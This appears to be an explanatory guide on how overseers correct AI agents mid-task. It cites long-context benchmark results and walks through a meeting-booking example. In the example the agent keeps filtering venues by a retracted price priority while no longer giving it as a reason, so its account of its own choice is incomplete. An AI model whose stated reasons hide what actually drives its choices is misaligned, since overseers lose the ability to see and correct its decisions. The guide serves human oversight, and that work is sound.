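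Long projects can depend heavily on earlier context. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks with about 33 requests each. On average, a request depended on 2.9 earlier results or decisions, some of them many messages back. A fresh agent would need to receive or recreate them. But an agent with access to the history may still use it incorrectly. The best of the five models answered only 48.45% of the requests correctly, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a task. Requests to return to an earlier version of the analysis were especially difficult, so an overseer should restate the earlier values rather than just write "go back to how it was".

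Feedback after an action can also correct beliefs that an agent would not question by itself. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), agents that could ask questions before acting but got no feedback afterwards had trouble when the user's preferences changed. Their old memories left them confident, so they rarely asked. Agents that received feedback on their actions replaced the outdated memories and improved quickly.

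### An example from start to finish

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to arrange a one-day meeting for 60 people and mistakenly says that the lowest price matters most. The venue actually has to be wheelchair accessible and as close to the station as possible, within a $4,000 limit.

Before the overseer notices, the agent puts price first in its written plan and cuts a list of 40 venues to the ten cheapest. It then pays a refundable deposit on the cheapest one and asks a caterer for a quote. It also saves a memory that this user prefers cheap options.

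The overseer writes, "Sorry, I need wheelchair access, close to the station." The agent apologizes and chooses the only accessible venue among the ten it kept, which is five miles from the station. It misses an accessible venue next to the station that costs $3,500, because that venue is among the 30 it discarded. The choice still looks like a reasonable response to the correction. The old priority continues to limit which venues the agent considers, even though the agent no longer gives it as a reason.

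A better correction first pauses payments and messages, then restates the whole request: the date, the 60 people, wheelchair access, the distance to the station and the $4,000 limit. It should also say that the list of ten is no longer valid and that the agent should choose again from all 40 venues. The agent made that list using the old priority and might not realise that the correction affects it.

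Next, the overseer inspects everything the agent has produced or changed since the mistake:

- **The plan:** Price should no longer come first, and no later step should assume the cheapest venue.
- **The memory:** The overseer should delete the note about cheap options in the memory system itself, then open a new session to check that it is gone. Asking the agent to forget it is unreliable.
- **The deposit:** Someone has to cancel it, or deliberately keep it until the new booking is certain.
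- **The caterer:** The quote may still be useful, but the caterer may need the new address.

The overseer can then give the restated request and all 40 venues to a few fresh copies of the agent that cannot book anything. If they all choose the venue next to the station and the corrected agent still prefers the distant one, the correction has failed. This check takes little work because it repeats only the choice of venue. Repeating a whole project would take far more, so for long tasks it makes sense to test only the decisions that the mistake could have affected most.

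In this case, the overseer can identify the decisions that depended on price, so it makes sense to try correcting the agent in place first. Restarting is better if the agent ranks venues by price again after a second correction, if the overseer can no longer tell which decisions depended on price, or if an undetected mistake would be serious.

A restart can lose useful facts. The first agent may have learned from a phone call that the lift at one venue is out of order until April. A new agent wouldn't know this, or that there is a deposit to cancel, and might book a venue that wheelchair users can't enter. The overseer should pass on such facts, along with the caterer's quote and any unfinished tasks, but not the old rankings. If the first agent writes this handover note, the overseer should check it for conclusions that still depend on price.

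An overseer can clear the agent's context and still keep a record of what happened. Claude Code, for example, saves conversations on the user's computer so that people can return to them. The overseer needs this record to find the deposit and the message to the caterer, because it shows when the mistake began and what the agent did afterwards. The record should be somewhere the new agent won't read it as part of its work, because reading it would put the old priority back in the context.
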